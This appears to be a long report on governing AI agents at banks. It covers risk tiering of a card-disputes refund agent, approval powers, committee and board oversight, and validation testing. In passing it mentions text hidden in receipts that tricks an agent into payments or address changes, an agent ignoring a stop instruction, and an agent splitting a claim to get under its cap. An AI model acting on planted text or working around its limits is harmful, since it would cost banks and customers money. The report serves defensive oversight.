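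Reviewers judge consequence by how bad a plausible failure could be. They learn little about this from an ordinary day, when the disputes agent pays $80 refunds to people who deserve them.

Reversibility is how fully the bank can undo an action. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the bank can pay it later, though by then the customer may have missed a bill payment. If the agent credits the wrong customer, the bank may be able to take the money back while it is still in the account. The bank would be much less likely to recover the money if the agent could send refunds to accounts at other banks.

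The disputes agent scores high on autonomy because it pays refunds immediately. If an agent's owner promises human approval, reviewers have to decide how much weight to give it. The OCC counts oversight as one of the grounds for classification, so an agent whose refunds all wait for approval could get a lower tier. But employees can start approving refunds out of habit, so a cautious bank would lower the tier only after seeing evidence that they catch errors.

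The breadth of an agent's permissions depends on what it can change as well as how much money it can move. In Kuehner-Hebert's article, Dortch says it is fine for an agent to move $100 a month from a customer's checking account to savings, but that banks don't want agents to change a customer's address, email or password. A new address costs the bank nothing at first, but a thief who tricked the agent into changing it could have replacement cards sent to the wrong house, a risk that a form measuring permissions only in dollars would miss.

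Data sensitivity covers both the data an agent reads and the data it passes on. Card transactions can reveal a customer's illness, religion or debts. Customer impact is separate, because an agent can read very little data and still decide whether a customer gets their money back.

A small error can grow when an agent is linked to other agents. Suppose a collections agent treats each refused dispute as an unpaid debt. Wrongly refusing an $80 dispute then leads to a late fee, and perhaps a mark on the customer's credit record, before anyone reviews the refusal. IBM Promontory cites effects like these as one reason agents often end up in a higher tier even when each component looks low-risk.

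### How much money the disputes agent could lose

Financial consequence is the easiest factor to quantify. With 10,000 cases a month, the disputes agent handles about 333 a day. If a fault made it pay the $500 maximum every time, it would cost the bank about $167,000 a day. That would total about $333,000 if staff took two days to find the fault, and nearly $1.2 million if they took a week.

A daily limit of $40,000 greatly reduces this, because a fault that staff find after two days can then cost at most $80,000. Normal refunds come to about $27,000 a day, so the limit leaves room for a day with about 50% more cases.

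The refund system can also alert someone when the agent reaches the limit. At $500 a payment, the faulty agent would reach it after 80 payments, about a quarter of the day's cases, so the bank would learn of the fault within hours. The refund system has to keep the running total and block further payments itself, because a faulty agent may ignore an instruction to stop at $40,000.

The bank would need to check the $40,000 daily limit against its own calendar. If all 10,000 cases arrive on 21 working days, the agent handles about 476 a day and pays about $38,000, so a slightly busy Monday would reach the limit and stop legitimate refunds. The limit also doesn't protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses. An agent that refused every claim would never reach the limit, but it would withhold about $27,000 a day from customers. Reviewers should record the amount withheld from customers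 separately from the bank's own exposure.

### Why a simple program can rank above a sophisticated model

The OCC compares a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. Suppose a bank has a ten-line program that pays any claim meeting certain rules. If someone mistypes one of the rules, the program may pay every claim it receives that day without anyone reading them first. Now suppose an advanced language model drafts internal memos and gets one in five wrong. That is a terrible error rate, but an employee reads each draft and can rewrite a bad one in a few minutes.

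Banks that reuse their model forms can get this ranking backwards if the forms award points for complexity. The banks may not rank the program at all, since SR 26-2 excludes software that follows fixed rules. The tiering process should therefore cover any system that can act, whatever technology it uses.

Sophistication should still affect the tier. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same claim every time, and a sentence hidden in a receipt can't trick it into making a payment. If the ten-line program and the disputes agent had the same login and limits, the agent should rank higher because it would be harder to predict. IBM Promontory similarly says that materiality, autonomy, decision impact and external exposure should drive the tier, "rather than technical complexity alone".

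### Adding up the scores

Once reviewers have scored each factor, they need a rule for turning the scores into a tier. Many scoring systems add or average the scores, which gives the same ranking. Wolters Kluwer (2026), for example, publishes an index of AI risk across bank functions in which each score is the average of risk exposure, regulatory intensity and the severity of the impact if controls fail. The index leaves out agentic systems. An average is reasonable for comparing broad areas of a bank, but it works less well for deciding what a single agent may do.

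This example compares three systems, each scored from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on every risk factor. The first is the disputes agent discussed earlier. The second is an agent that deletes old dispute files and reads only their case numbers and dates. If it deleted the files of open cases, the bank would permanently lose the evidence it needs to settle them. The third is an assistant that reads full customer files and drafts internal memos. One rule sets the tier by the average score, with below 2.5 as low, 2.5 to 3.4 as medium, and 3.5 or more as high. The alternative rule uses the highest score, with 1 or 2 as low, 3 as medium, and 4 or 5 as high.

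| Factor | Disputes agent | File-deletion agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Breadth of permissions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Customer impact | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Links to other agents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Tier by average | Medium | Low | Low |
| Tier by worst factor | High | High | Medium |

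Averaging the scores puts the file-deletion agent in the same tier as the drafting assistant, although the agent can permanently destroy evidence and the assistant can only write a bad memo. With seven factors, raising a single score from 1 to 5 raises the average by just 0.57, so an irreversible action has little effect on the result when the other scores are low. Adding more factors to the form makes this worse because each one counts for less.

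The worst-factor rule catches the file-deletion agent, but it also moves the drafting assistant up to medium solely because of the data it reads. Most useful agents will score 4 or 5 on at least one factor, so nearly all of a bank's agents could end up in the high tier, leaving reviewers too little time to examine any of them properly. Irreversibility is especially likely to cause this, because nobody can unsend even a trivial letter. The rule also ignores how risks add up, so an agent that scored 3 on all seven factors would get the same tier as the drafting assistant, which scores 3 on only one.

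A better rule is to use the average but add a few minimum tiers. The bank could assign a high tier, whatever the average, to any agent that can cause serious, irreversible harm, or that pays out money or decides a customer's rights without a person's approval. The disputes agent and the file-deletion agent would then both be high tier, while the drafting assistant would stay low. Somebody has to judge what "serious" means, but reviewers can debate that openly, whereas the judgments behind an average are hard to see.

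Any scheme with only three tiers will group very different agents together. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a comparable problem in finance in the early 2000s, when the market and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, even though the label covered both corporate debt and complex products built from mortgage-related securities. To avoid the same mistake, a bank can record each agent's factor scores and daily exposure beside its tier in the inventory. A committee looking at 40 "high" agents can then see which could lose $167,000 a day and which could lose far more.

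### The Treasury framework ranks the institution

In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general AI framework to finance. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as a way to help institutions evaluate AI use cases and manage risks throughout a system's life. Adoption is voluntary, as an article on the legal site Mondaq notes.

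The framework ranks the institution, not the individual agent. KPMG, which contributed to the framework, explains the ranking in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). An institution first completes a questionnaire on six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of AI from outside suppliers, organizational goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four stages of adoption, Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. Each stage has a set of control objectives, which are statements of what the institution's controls should achieve. The Initial stage has 21 and the Embedded stage has 230.

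A bank whose only AI system was the disputes agent would be hard to place in a single stage. At the Minimal stage, AI does not face customers or handle sensitive data, so the bank is past that stage. The Embedded stage includes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, but it also includes AI integrated across the whole institution, and this bank has one agent in one department. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* notes that the questionnaire is subjective and that people in the same organization may answer it differently. It advises leaning toward the more mature stage, because a bank that underestimates its stage can miss essential controls.

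Even after the bank identifies the right stage, it still has to tier its agents. All 230 objectives apply at the Embedded stage, and a reviewer can't tell from the stage alone whether the disputes agent needs more scrutiny than the drafting assistant. KPMG says the framework is not itself a risk assessment. It is most useful as a checklist of controls the bank should have somewhere, from which reviewers can choose more or fewer according to the tier. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that they work, so a small bank doesn't have to invent its own.

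### How owners get a lower tier than they should

A high tier means more tests, more signatures and a later launch, so owners have a reason to understate an agent's risk. Many do so unintentionally, by describing how they plan to use the agent in its first month and forgetting what else its login would let it do.

One way to get a lower risk tier is to split the agent into parts. The head of card disputes could register a "claims reader" that recommends decisions but can't move money, a "payment script" that carries out the recommendations but makes no decisions, and a "letter writer" that handles text. Each part could be rated low or medium risk on its own. Together they still decide and pay 10,000 disputes a month, with no person between the decision and the payment, and their combined exposure is still $167,000 a day.

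To detect this, a reviewer can trace one finished refund from the payment back to the claim, listing every system involved and every point at which a person could have stopped it. If one system's output triggers the next without a person's approval, the bank should tier them as a single use case. Reviewers can start with entries that have the same owner and launch date and closely related purposes. Splitting a system can also improve security, since a component that reads receipts from strangers is safer without a payment tool. In that case, reviewers should leave the design alone and give every part the tier of the whole.

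A request file can understate an agent's permissions. It might give a limit of $500 when the agent's login on the refund system allows $5,000, perhaps because an engineer copied the settings from a supervisor's account. Reviewers who read only the file won't see the discrepancy, so they need a list of permissions taken directly from the refund system. They can also try a $501 payment in a test environment to see whether the system blocks it. After launch, they can compare the actions in the logs with those in the file.

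Owners can overstate human oversight in the same way. If an owner writes in the file that an employee reviews each refund, and a proper review takes about three minutes, the bank can check the approval times to see whether the reviews happen. If a few hundred approvals took two seconds each, the agent is in effect acting alone, and the bank should assign its risk tier on that basis.

The inventory can reveal problems that no single file shows. If the medium tier starts at an average score of 2.5 and a third of the agents score exactly 2.4, owners have probably learned the cutoff and are scoring to stay below it. IBM Promontory has the second line challenge tiers to keep them consistent across use cases, and has internal audit check whether the bank applies them consistently. Both jobs are easier when the inventory records who proposed each score and who changed it.

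The bank also has to update the tier as the agent changes. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again when it changes materially. An owner could get the disputes agent approved with a $100 cap and an employee checking every payment, then raise the cap and drop the checks in steps too small to look material. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each proposed change with the version the bank last authorized, because comparing it with last week's settings will always show a small difference.

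## Dividing the decision among business, risk functions and board

The disputes agent is in the high tier, so someone senior has to approve it. The bank still has to decide who that is and what everyone else involved may do. A form with ten signatures can leave this unclear, because a privacy officer who signed may have agreed to the launch or only confirmed that she read the file.

### Five powers

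People who take part in authorizing an agent may have the power to propose it, advise on it, block it, approve it, or accept the risk that remains once its controls are in place.

The use-case owner makes the proposal. This role carries more power than it appears to, because the proposal sets the terms of the debate. A committee asked to approve a $500 cap will probably discuss whether $500 is safe, and may never ask how many disputes the agent could settle with a cap of $100.

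An adviser gives an opinion that the approver must consider but may reject. Approvers take advice more seriously when they have to answer it in writing, because few people want a record showing that they ignored a warning without a reason.

A function with the power to block can stop an agent until someone fixes a particular problem. This gives the second line the influence that effective challenge requires, but when several functions have this power, they can block many proposals. If six functions each clear 90% of proposals at first review and their objections are unrelated, only 53% of proposals get past all six. The bank can limit the number of blocks by restricting each function to its own subject and requiring it to state what would lift the block. The security chief could then block the disputes agent because its login opens mortgage files, but not because he doubts that customers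 will like it.

Approval is the decision that the agent may act, under stated conditions, once no block remains. Accepting the remaining risk means being the named person accountable for losses and mistakes that the controls will not prevent. In NIST's definition of authorization, one senior official does both. That works for small agents, but a bank has good reason to separate the two roles for an agent that pays out money. If a risk committee both approves the agent and accepts its risk, the business keeps the savings while responsibility for the losses is spread across the committee's members, so in practice no one is accountable for them.

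A manager can accept only the bank's own losses, and only up to the amount she has authority to write off. She can't accept on customers' behalf that some of them will go without refunds they are legally owed. The bank needs a remedy for those errors, such as an easy way for customers to have an employee review a refused claim.

### A decision table

The OCC leaves the division of these powers to the banks. According to Morrison Foerster, the governance component of its examiner framework suggests that the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and use-case owners, with "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". A gate is a point, such as the end of testing or the first live payment, where someone has to agree before work continues. A bank could divide the powers at the launch gate like this:

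| Tier | Use-case owner | Owner's superiors | Security, legal, compliance, privacy, vendor risk | MRM | Risk committee | Board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Proposes | Line manager approves and accepts the risk | Set standard conditions in advance; may block | Advises on request | Receives a list | No part | Checks a sample |
| Medium | Proposes | Division head approves and accepts the risk | Advise; may block | Advises; may block | Settles disagreements | Receives totals | Checks a sample |
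| High | Proposes | Division head accepts the risk | Advise; may block | Validates; may block | Approves | Receives a report on the agent | Checks the process |
| Any tier, but outside the board's limits | Proposes | Division head accepts the risk if the board agrees | Advise; may block | Validates; may block | Recommends | Approves or refuses | Checks the process |

The technology team, which has no column, builds the agent and advises at every tier. The person who proposes an agent never approves it. The business accepts the risk at every tier, but approval moves away from the business as the possible harm grows.

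The head of card disputes proposes deploying the disputes agent, and the risk functions review it. Suppose security finds that the agent's login opens mortgage files. It blocks the launch until an engineer removes the access the next day. Model risk management (MRM) finds that the agent decides 1% of all cases wrongly, but 6% of those with receipts in foreign currencies. MRM could block the launch until the developers improve the agent, but it advises the committee to approve the agent on condition that employees handle cases with foreign-currency receipts.

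The risk committee approves on those terms. The head of retail banking then accepts the remaining risk: about 100 wrong decisions a month, totaling $8,000, and a loss of up to $80,000 if a fault runs for two days at the $40,000 daily limit. The head of card disputes couldn't have accepted this risk if she had authority to write off only up to $25,000. Customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses bear part of the $8,000, so the committee also requires every refusal letter to explain how to reach an employee.

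If the owner had proposed an agent that waits for an employee to approve each refund, and the reviewers had put it in the medium tier, the head of retail banking could have approved it without the committee. Reviewers therefore have to agree on the tier before anyone applies the table.

### Where to place the approval

#### A central AI committee

Many companies start with a single AI committee, with members from the business, technology, legal and risk functions. It applies one standard to every division and makes good use of the few people who understand agents. It can also notice that thirty agents across divisions run on the same supplier's language model, which no single division would see.

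Meeting time limits how many cases a committee can decide. A committee that meets for two hours a month and spends fifteen minutes on each case can decide 96 cases a year. At that rate, it would need more than six years to decide the more than 600 AI use cases that HSBC has in deployment.

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) by Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a global financial services firm it calls FinCo. After employees began using AI tools without permission in late 2022, FinCo set up AI Review Committees with members from several functions. Each proposal received a risk rating. Regional committees met monthly to decide low- and medium-risk cases, and a corporate committee met quarterly to decide high-risk ones.

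This approval process was tiered, but the rating only determined which committee a proposal went to, and every proposal still had to wait for a meeting. A low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to approve. Employees even needed permission from the legal team and a review committee to use FinGPT, an internal tool that already logged conversations, masked personal details and blocked outbound internet traffic. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria. Employees went back to unapproved tools, and FinCo's board ordered a redesign.

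The account rests on interviews with seventeen leaders at one firm, and it can't separate the effect of having committees from that of their slow calendar. The early demand at FinCo also came largely from people who wanted to draft messages and summarize reports. A three-month wait is hard to justify for a drafting tool but easier for an agent that pays customers. The disputes agent would have had a more basic problem at FinCo, because the firm's responsible AI principles included "no automated decision-making".

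#### Business units within central rules

Another approach is to let each division approve its own agents under rules that a central team writes. Van der Meulen and colleagues found a version of this at a different organization, described only as highly regulated. High-risk initiatives went to a full committee, medium-risk ones could go ahead on self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk ones proceeded on their own with approved tools. Staff filled in a short form, which reviewers could read without calling a meeting. The organization also periodically checked whether the risk of initiatives had grown, which guards against a small experiment turning into a large system under its original approval.

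Bankers who favor this design point out that agents have become easy to build. In The Asian Banker's *Banks move from digital tools to AI colleagues*, Céline Le Cotonnec, chief data and innovation officer at Bank of Singapore, says employees can now build and connect agents without waiting for a long IT project. She argues that the IT department should shift from building systems to governing them through standards, security and guardrails. A division also knows its own work better than a group committee does. The head of retail banking, for example, will notice sooner that disputes rise after Christmas.

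A division that approves its own agents has a conflict of interest, because those agents improve its results. Approvals that are harmless individually can also add up to a risk nobody agreed to. If ten divisions each approve an agent with a $40,000 daily limit, and all ten agents run on the same language model, one bad update could cost the bank $400,000 a day even though every division followed the rules. The central rules therefore need to limit the total, and someone outside the divisions has to monitor it.

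Placing a risk officer inside the team can soften the conflict. At another financial firm in the CISR briefing, the data platform team included a dedicated risk officer from the first day, who took part in every operations meeting. The team later passed a full audit with no findings. Van der Meulen and colleagues credit the officer's direct link to legal and audit staff. They don't identify the auditors, though, and a clean result means less if the auditors had helped shape the work. An officer who has spent a year with a team may also find it hard to stop the project in its last week. For a high-tier agent, the bank could have the embedded officer advise and give a colleague outside the team the power to block it.

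#### Existing risk committees

A bank can also add agents to the agenda of its existing risk committees. IBM Promontory favors building controls for agents "without creating parallel governance". The OCC (2026) takes a similar approach in its examiner framework, reasoning that AI can add to or change the operational, compliance and credit risks a bank already manages.

The members of an existing committee already know how much risk the board will tolerate, and senior managers are used to obeying them.

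On the other hand, an existing committee may have little time to review an agent and little knowledge of how agents work. An agent discussed late in a long meeting about loan losses will get little scrutiny, and members who can read a credit forecast may not think to ask whether text in a receipt could trick the agent. An agent's risks also tend to fall under several committees. The model risk committee might look at the disputes agent's error rate, the operational risk committee at what happens in an outage, and a technology committee at its access. Each could accept the risks it reviewed without anyone judging the overall risk. The bank can avoid this by naming one lead committee for each high-tier agent and having the others advise it.

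A mixture like the one in the decision table works best for a bank with more than a few dozen agents. Divisions approve low- and medium-tier agents within central rules. An existing risk committee, with a technical specialist attending, approves high-tier ones. A small central team writes the rules, keeps the inventory and checks the tiers, but does not approve agents. A separate AI committee makes sense for the first year or two, while the other committees learn, and the bank should give it an end date. The highly regulated organization in the CISR briefing merged its scattered committees as it found out what worked, and closed those it no longer needed.

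### What HSBC and DBS have set up

According to IMD, a Swiss business school, HSBC strengthened its oversight with a Group AI Review Committee and AI Review Councils across its business lines, to hold all AI deployments to its ethical and risk standards. The bank has more than 600 AI use cases, so the councils presumably decide most of them and leave the rest to the group committee.

HSBC's page on AI requires, at a minimum, that any use of data for AI be assessed for suitability, quality, privacy, confidentiality and legality. The page does not identify who approves an agent or who sits on the committee and councils. Membership matters because a council made up only of business-line managers would be approving its own projects. Including risk staff with the power to block projects would make the council a real check.

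At DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, a "senior-level committee" oversees AI use cases for legal compliance and ethical integrity, according to the bank's *Responsible AI in banking*. Under the bank's framework, data and models should be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. Celent's *DBS's Responsible AI and Data Use Framework* (2025), a summary based on information from the bank, reports that the framework covers more than 800 models and that DBS introduced more than 20 generative AI uses with it in the previous year. A senior committee cannot examine 800 models closely, so its main work must be to set the rules and take the hardest cases.

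DBS has also set a limit that applies to all agents before any one is considered for approval. An executive of the bank told Computer Weekly that AI capabilities were advancing, "for argument's sake", five times as fast as the means to govern and control agents, and that the bank had to close this gap before it would allow autonomy. At a bank with such a rule, the head of card disputes could propose an agent that prepares refunds for an employee to approve, but one that issues refunds by itself would have to wait until senior management changed the rule, however well it did in testing.

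A general limit of this kind prevents many arguments. But it treats all autonomous agents alike, including those that could do little harm, so management needs to say what evidence would lead it to relax the limit.

### The chief AI officer

Several banks have recently put one executive in charge of AI. HSBC appointed David Rice as its first chief AI officer. TechRound reports that UBS created the same post in October 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia did so in December, and NatWest appointed a chief AI research officer in June.

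The chief AI officer's job is mainly to get the company to use AI well. In PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), this officer leads the AI agenda and coordinates it with the heads of the business units, finance, legal, risk and human resources. At some companies the chief strategy officer or chief operating officer does this work, and PwC considers the title less important than having someone accountable for the plan. HSBC describes Rice's role as "clear enterprise leadership for AI adoption". TechRound links the appointment to commercial goals, noting that the bank's chief executive aims for a return on tangible equity (a measure of profit relative to shareholders' capital) of more than 17% from 2026 to 2028.

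An executive responsible for getting agents into use should not also approve them. Suppose a bank's chief AI officer earns a bonus if 50 agents are in use by the end of December. In mid-December, a disputes agent would be the fiftieth, but the model risk management team wants three more weeks to test it, which would push the launch into January. Even a scrupulous officer will find it easy to believe that two weeks of testing are enough.

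Committees of risk specialists tend to overlook the harm done by delay, because they are blamed for a bad agent but not for failing to launch a good one. At FinCo, business sponsors of AI projects faced committees where people focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new opportunities. Combining the roles by letting a chief AI officer approve agents would correct that imbalance. Giving the officer a seat on the committee would also correct it, while leaving the final decision with people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

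The bank could let its chief AI officer propose agents, help write the technical standards and advise the risk committee, without letting her approve agents or lift another function's block. She should not be the one to accept the risk either, since retail banking will bear any losses from the disputes agent. Reporting lines matter as much as the committee's rules. If the head of MRM reports to the chief AI officer and she sets his salary, he will find it hard to use his power to block agents.

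### When functions disagree

When functions disagree about facts, a test will settle the question faster than a meeting. If the technology team believes the agent's error rate is 1% and model risk management believes it is 3%, they can run the agent on 500 more past cases. About 5 wrong decisions would support the 1% figure, and about 15 would support 3%.

Other disagreements arise because functions want incompatible things. The privacy officer may want the bank to delete the agent's records of each case after 30 days, while model risk management needs a year of records to find out whether the agent refuses valid claims. Both have sound reasons, and they may find a compromise, such as keeping the records for a year without customers' names. If they can't, the decision should go to the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both. In some financial groups the entire second line reports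 to a chief risk officer, who can decide quickly. Where privacy reports to the general counsel instead, the decision goes to the risk committee.

A disagreement may also be about how much risk is acceptable. Security might agree that an attack on the agent is unlikely but still think the possible loss is too high. The risk committee's job is to make that judgment, so it should be able to overrule the security chief. It should record the objection, and the security chief should be able to take it to the chair of the board's risk committee. The committee can't overrule a legal block, because a vote can't change what the law requires. The owner has to change the design or persuade the lawyers that they have misread the law.

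#### Time limits

Without a deadline, a reviewer can block an agent by not answering. The bank might allow ten working days to review a medium-tier agent and thirty for a high-tier one, not counting the time the owner spends gathering missing information.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses the deadline. It is better to send the case automatically to the reviewer's superior, who has to decide or find someone who can. Treating silence as consent could let an agent that pays out money go live because someone was on holiday, while treating it as refusal lets a busy reviewer block a project without giving a reason. For low-tier agents that only read and draft, however, silence can safely count as consent.

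Reviewers should know what a delay costs. An employee needs about 15 minutes to settle a dispute, so each month without the agent takes up to 2,500 hours of staff time, or $100,000 at $40 an hour. That doesn't justify launching an agent that cheats customers, but a committee should see the figure before it spends another month discussing the wording of a letter. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking the time to each decision alongside risk incidents, so that leaders can see the harm from both delays and incidents.

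#### Urgent exceptions

Sometimes a bank can't wait for the next meeting. Suppose thieves steal card numbers from a large retailer, and disputes rise from 333 to 700 a day for two weeks. Refunds would come to about $56,000 a day, so the agent would reach its $40,000 limit and leave customers waiting. The head of card disputes asks the bank to remove the limit.

A good exception grants less than the requester asked for. The chair of the risk committee, acting between meetings, could raise the daily limit from $40,000 to $60,000 for 14 days. A two-day fault could then cost $120,000 instead of $80,000, and the head of retail banking would have to accept that larger possible loss. The bank could add a temporary control, such as having employees approve every refund above $200. The refund system should restore the old limit automatically on the fifteenth day, because people are likely to forget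 once the crisis has passed.

Owners may also ask to launch an agent before model risk management (MRM) has finished its tests. SR 11-7 called for deadlines and limits on use in such cases, and these suit agents too. But the urgent need has to come from outside the project, such as a wave of fraud, rather than from a supplier's expiring discount.

The risk committee should list every exception and review each one at its next meeting. If the disputes agent has needed a higher limit four times in a year, the limit is probably wrong, and the owner should propose a new one through the normal process.

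### What internal audit does

Internal audit checks whether the bank followed its own process and whether that process works, but it cannot approve or block an agent. HSBC's arrangement is typical of large banks. According to HSBC's *Internal control*, Global Internal Audit gives independent assurance on the design and operation of the group's risk management and controls, and its head reports functionally to the chair of the board's audit committee.

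An auditor might review the files for 20 authorizations from the past year. She would check that the person who approved each agent had the authority to, that someone produced evidence before each block was lifted, and that temporary exceptions ended on time. For the disputes agent, she could look up who approved the $500 cap and compare the approval with the settings in the refund system. She should also look for agents that never went through the process, because a sample of approved agents can't include them.

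Owners often want an auditor present when the committee decides, hoping to avoid criticism later. An auditor can help by telling the committee what records she will need, such as the reason for each refusal. If she attends regularly, the minutes should list her as an observer, or others may take her silence for agreement.

PwC suggests that the riskiest systems may warrant independent validation or assurance by internal audit or an outside firm. Internal auditors who validated the disputes agent could not credibly audit it later. A bank that needs a second opinion can therefore hire an outside firm and leave its own auditors free to examine how the bank used the firm's findings.

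### The board's part

#### What it keeps and what it delegates

A board can't and shouldn't review every agent individually. HSBC's board, for example, sets the overall level and types of risk that the group will accept in pursuing its strategy. For agents, a board might add a few specific limits. It could require a person's approval for any payment over $1,000, and cap at $2 million the amount that all agents running on one supplier's model could together lose in a day. Any proposal that exceeded these limits would go to the board. The disputes agent is within both, so the directors would learn about it from a report.

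Boards delegate most of the work to committees, though directors keep their legal duty of oversight. According to PwC, the full board typically oversees AI strategy. The audit committee oversees the governance of AI models, the use of AI in financial reporting, and AI risk as part of the company's general risk management. The compensation committee looks at the effects on staff, pay and incentives, and the nominating and governance committee looks at the board's own skills and what the company tells investors. Large banks usually also have a board risk committee, which is naturally suited to handling the limits on agents. This leaves the audit committee free to examine whether the controls work.

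The compensation committee's role is easy to overlook. If it approves bonuses based on the number of agents in use, it creates the conflict of interest that the rest of the governance structure is supposed to contain.

Few companies have created a board committee just for technology. According to PwC, 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021. EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season* gives the same current figure and puts the 2018 share at 10%. Most of the growth therefore came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and interest in AI surged. EY finds that most companies have instead widened the duties of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee.

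Part of the explanation is that most boards have few committees. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, have three or fewer, typically audit, compensation, and nominating and governance. In the S&P 500, 37% have four, 22% have five and 16% have six or more. Financial companies have more committees than most, and 20% of them have six or more.

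A technology committee gives directors time to learn about AI, and many of them need it. In PwC's survey of directors, 71% named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. But the committee's members can become enthusiastic about the projects they follow, and other directors may stop asking questions about those projects. An audit committee is more skeptical by habit, but it already has the company's accounts to oversee. A bank with a working risk committee has little reason to add a technology committee just to supervise agents, and would do better to recruit a director who understands them.

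#### What it needs to see

Few directors are satisfied with the information they get about AI. PwC found that only 18% rated the metrics linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance as good or excellent, and 25% gave that rating to information on AI investments and their returns.

PwC proposes several risk measures for the board, including the share of AI uses that have a risk tier, the share of high-risk systems that have passed validation and had an independent assessment, and the number of significant incidents. These are useful for following trends, but a report of no incidents may mean that nobody is looking for them, and a percentage can hide the individual cases that matter. If a bank has 40 high-tier agents and 95% have passed validation, the directors need to know which two have not and whether those agents are running.

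The OCC's suggestions for internal reporting, as Morrison Foerster summarizes them, are closer to what a director could act on. They cover important uses and their owners, significant changes, exceptions, incidents, payments to put customers right, concentrations and the results of assurance work. For the disputes agent, a quarterly entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the disputes agent |
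|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card disputes; the head of retail banking has accepted the risk |
| Significant changes | Supplier released a new language model; MRM retested the agent before the switch |
| Control exceptions | Daily limit of $60,000 for 14 days, now back to $40,000 |
| Incidents | Agent paid 12 claims twice, for a loss of $960; staff found the fault the same day |
| Customer remediation | Bank repaid 60 customers whose claims the agent had wrongly refused, $4,800 in all |
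| Concentration | Runs on the same language model as 27 other agents |
| Assurance results | Internal audit found two exceptions with no recorded reason |

The directors will probably spend most of their time on the concentration of agents on one language model. The sums in the other rows are tiny for a large bank, but a fault in that model could affect 28 agents at once, and only the board or a senior committee can decide whether the bank should pay for a second supplier.

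The board should hear about serious incidents before the quarterly report. PwC advises boards to agree in advance on what triggers an early warning. The bank should base the trigger on harm to customers as well as on its own losses, and set it low enough to give the board time to act. Suppose management must alert the board once an agent has wrongly refused 1,000 customers. If the disputes agent's error rate rose to 5% and every error were a refusal, the agent would take two months to reach that number. A second trigger, which alerts the risk committee at 100 customers, would go off within a week.

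## How model risk teams test a system that acts

Model risk management (MRM) has to tell the risk committee how well the disputes agent works before the committee decides on it. MRM can keep the three parts of validation from SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 (conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring), but it has to change the tests within them. Validators have to check what the agent looked up, whom it paid, and whether it stopped when it should have, whereas for the fraud score they check a number.

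*Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that traditional validation falls short for agents because it assumes that a bank knows a model's inputs, calculations and outputs when it registers the model. An agent can take different actions after identical instructions, hand part of its task to another agent, and change the bank's records itself.

### Reviewing the whole system

For an agent, a review of conceptual soundness covers the language model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and the points where it hands work to people or other systems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose testing the agent as the bank has deployed it, with the same model version, settings, tools and credentials. The same product poses different risks with read-only access in a test environment than with live payment credentials. Hsu formerly led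 the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

Under their working draft, the bank makes a claim that tests can disprove. For the disputes agent, the claim might be that it settles card disputes without approval, pays at most $500 per case, never changes an address, and hands every case with a foreign-currency receipt to an employee. If the agent decided even one foreign-currency case itself, the claim would be false. The draft provides a format for evidence but no data on whether banks that use it catch more faults.

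Validators can find some faults before running any test by following one claim through the design. Suppose the refund system takes too long to answer and the agent tries again. If the system doesn't attach a unique reference to each claim, it may pay the customer twice, even if the language model reads every receipt correctly.

The language model itself is harder to review because the supplier rarely reveals its training data. SR 26-2 acknowledges the same difficulty with the vendor models it covers, and the Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with others may be more practical than examining its theory. Validators can make such a comparison by giving the same 500 disputes to the agent, a rival language model and experienced staff. They can also ask whether a task needs a language model at all. For example, ordinary software can check whether a customer met the deadline for filing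 a claim, and it will give the same answer every time.

### Testing complete task runs

Outcomes analysis for an agent means giving it complete cases and recording every step, because it can reach the right result in the wrong way. The agent might pay the right refund after opening a file it had no reason to read, or correctly refuse a claim without looking at the receipt. *FinTrace* (2026), a study of how language models use financial tools, criticizes existing evaluations for mostly scoring single tool calls when failures in long tasks often develop over the whole run.

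In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their work validating AI systems at financial institutions. They recommend checking final answers, partial records such as the documents an agent retrieved, and full records of its tool calls. The more power an agent has over real systems, the more its validators need the full record. Their position paper reports no measured results, but its reasoning is easy to apply to the disputes agent.

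| Test case | What the agent should do | What validators look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant charged $80 twice | Refund $80 | One payment, to the right account |
| A valid claim for $620 | Hand it to an employee | No attempt to split it into $500 and $120 |
| A dispute about a bank transfer | Decline it and send it to the right team | No refund, and no search of unrelated accounts |
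| The refund system stops responding | Find out whether the payment went through before retrying | No second payment |
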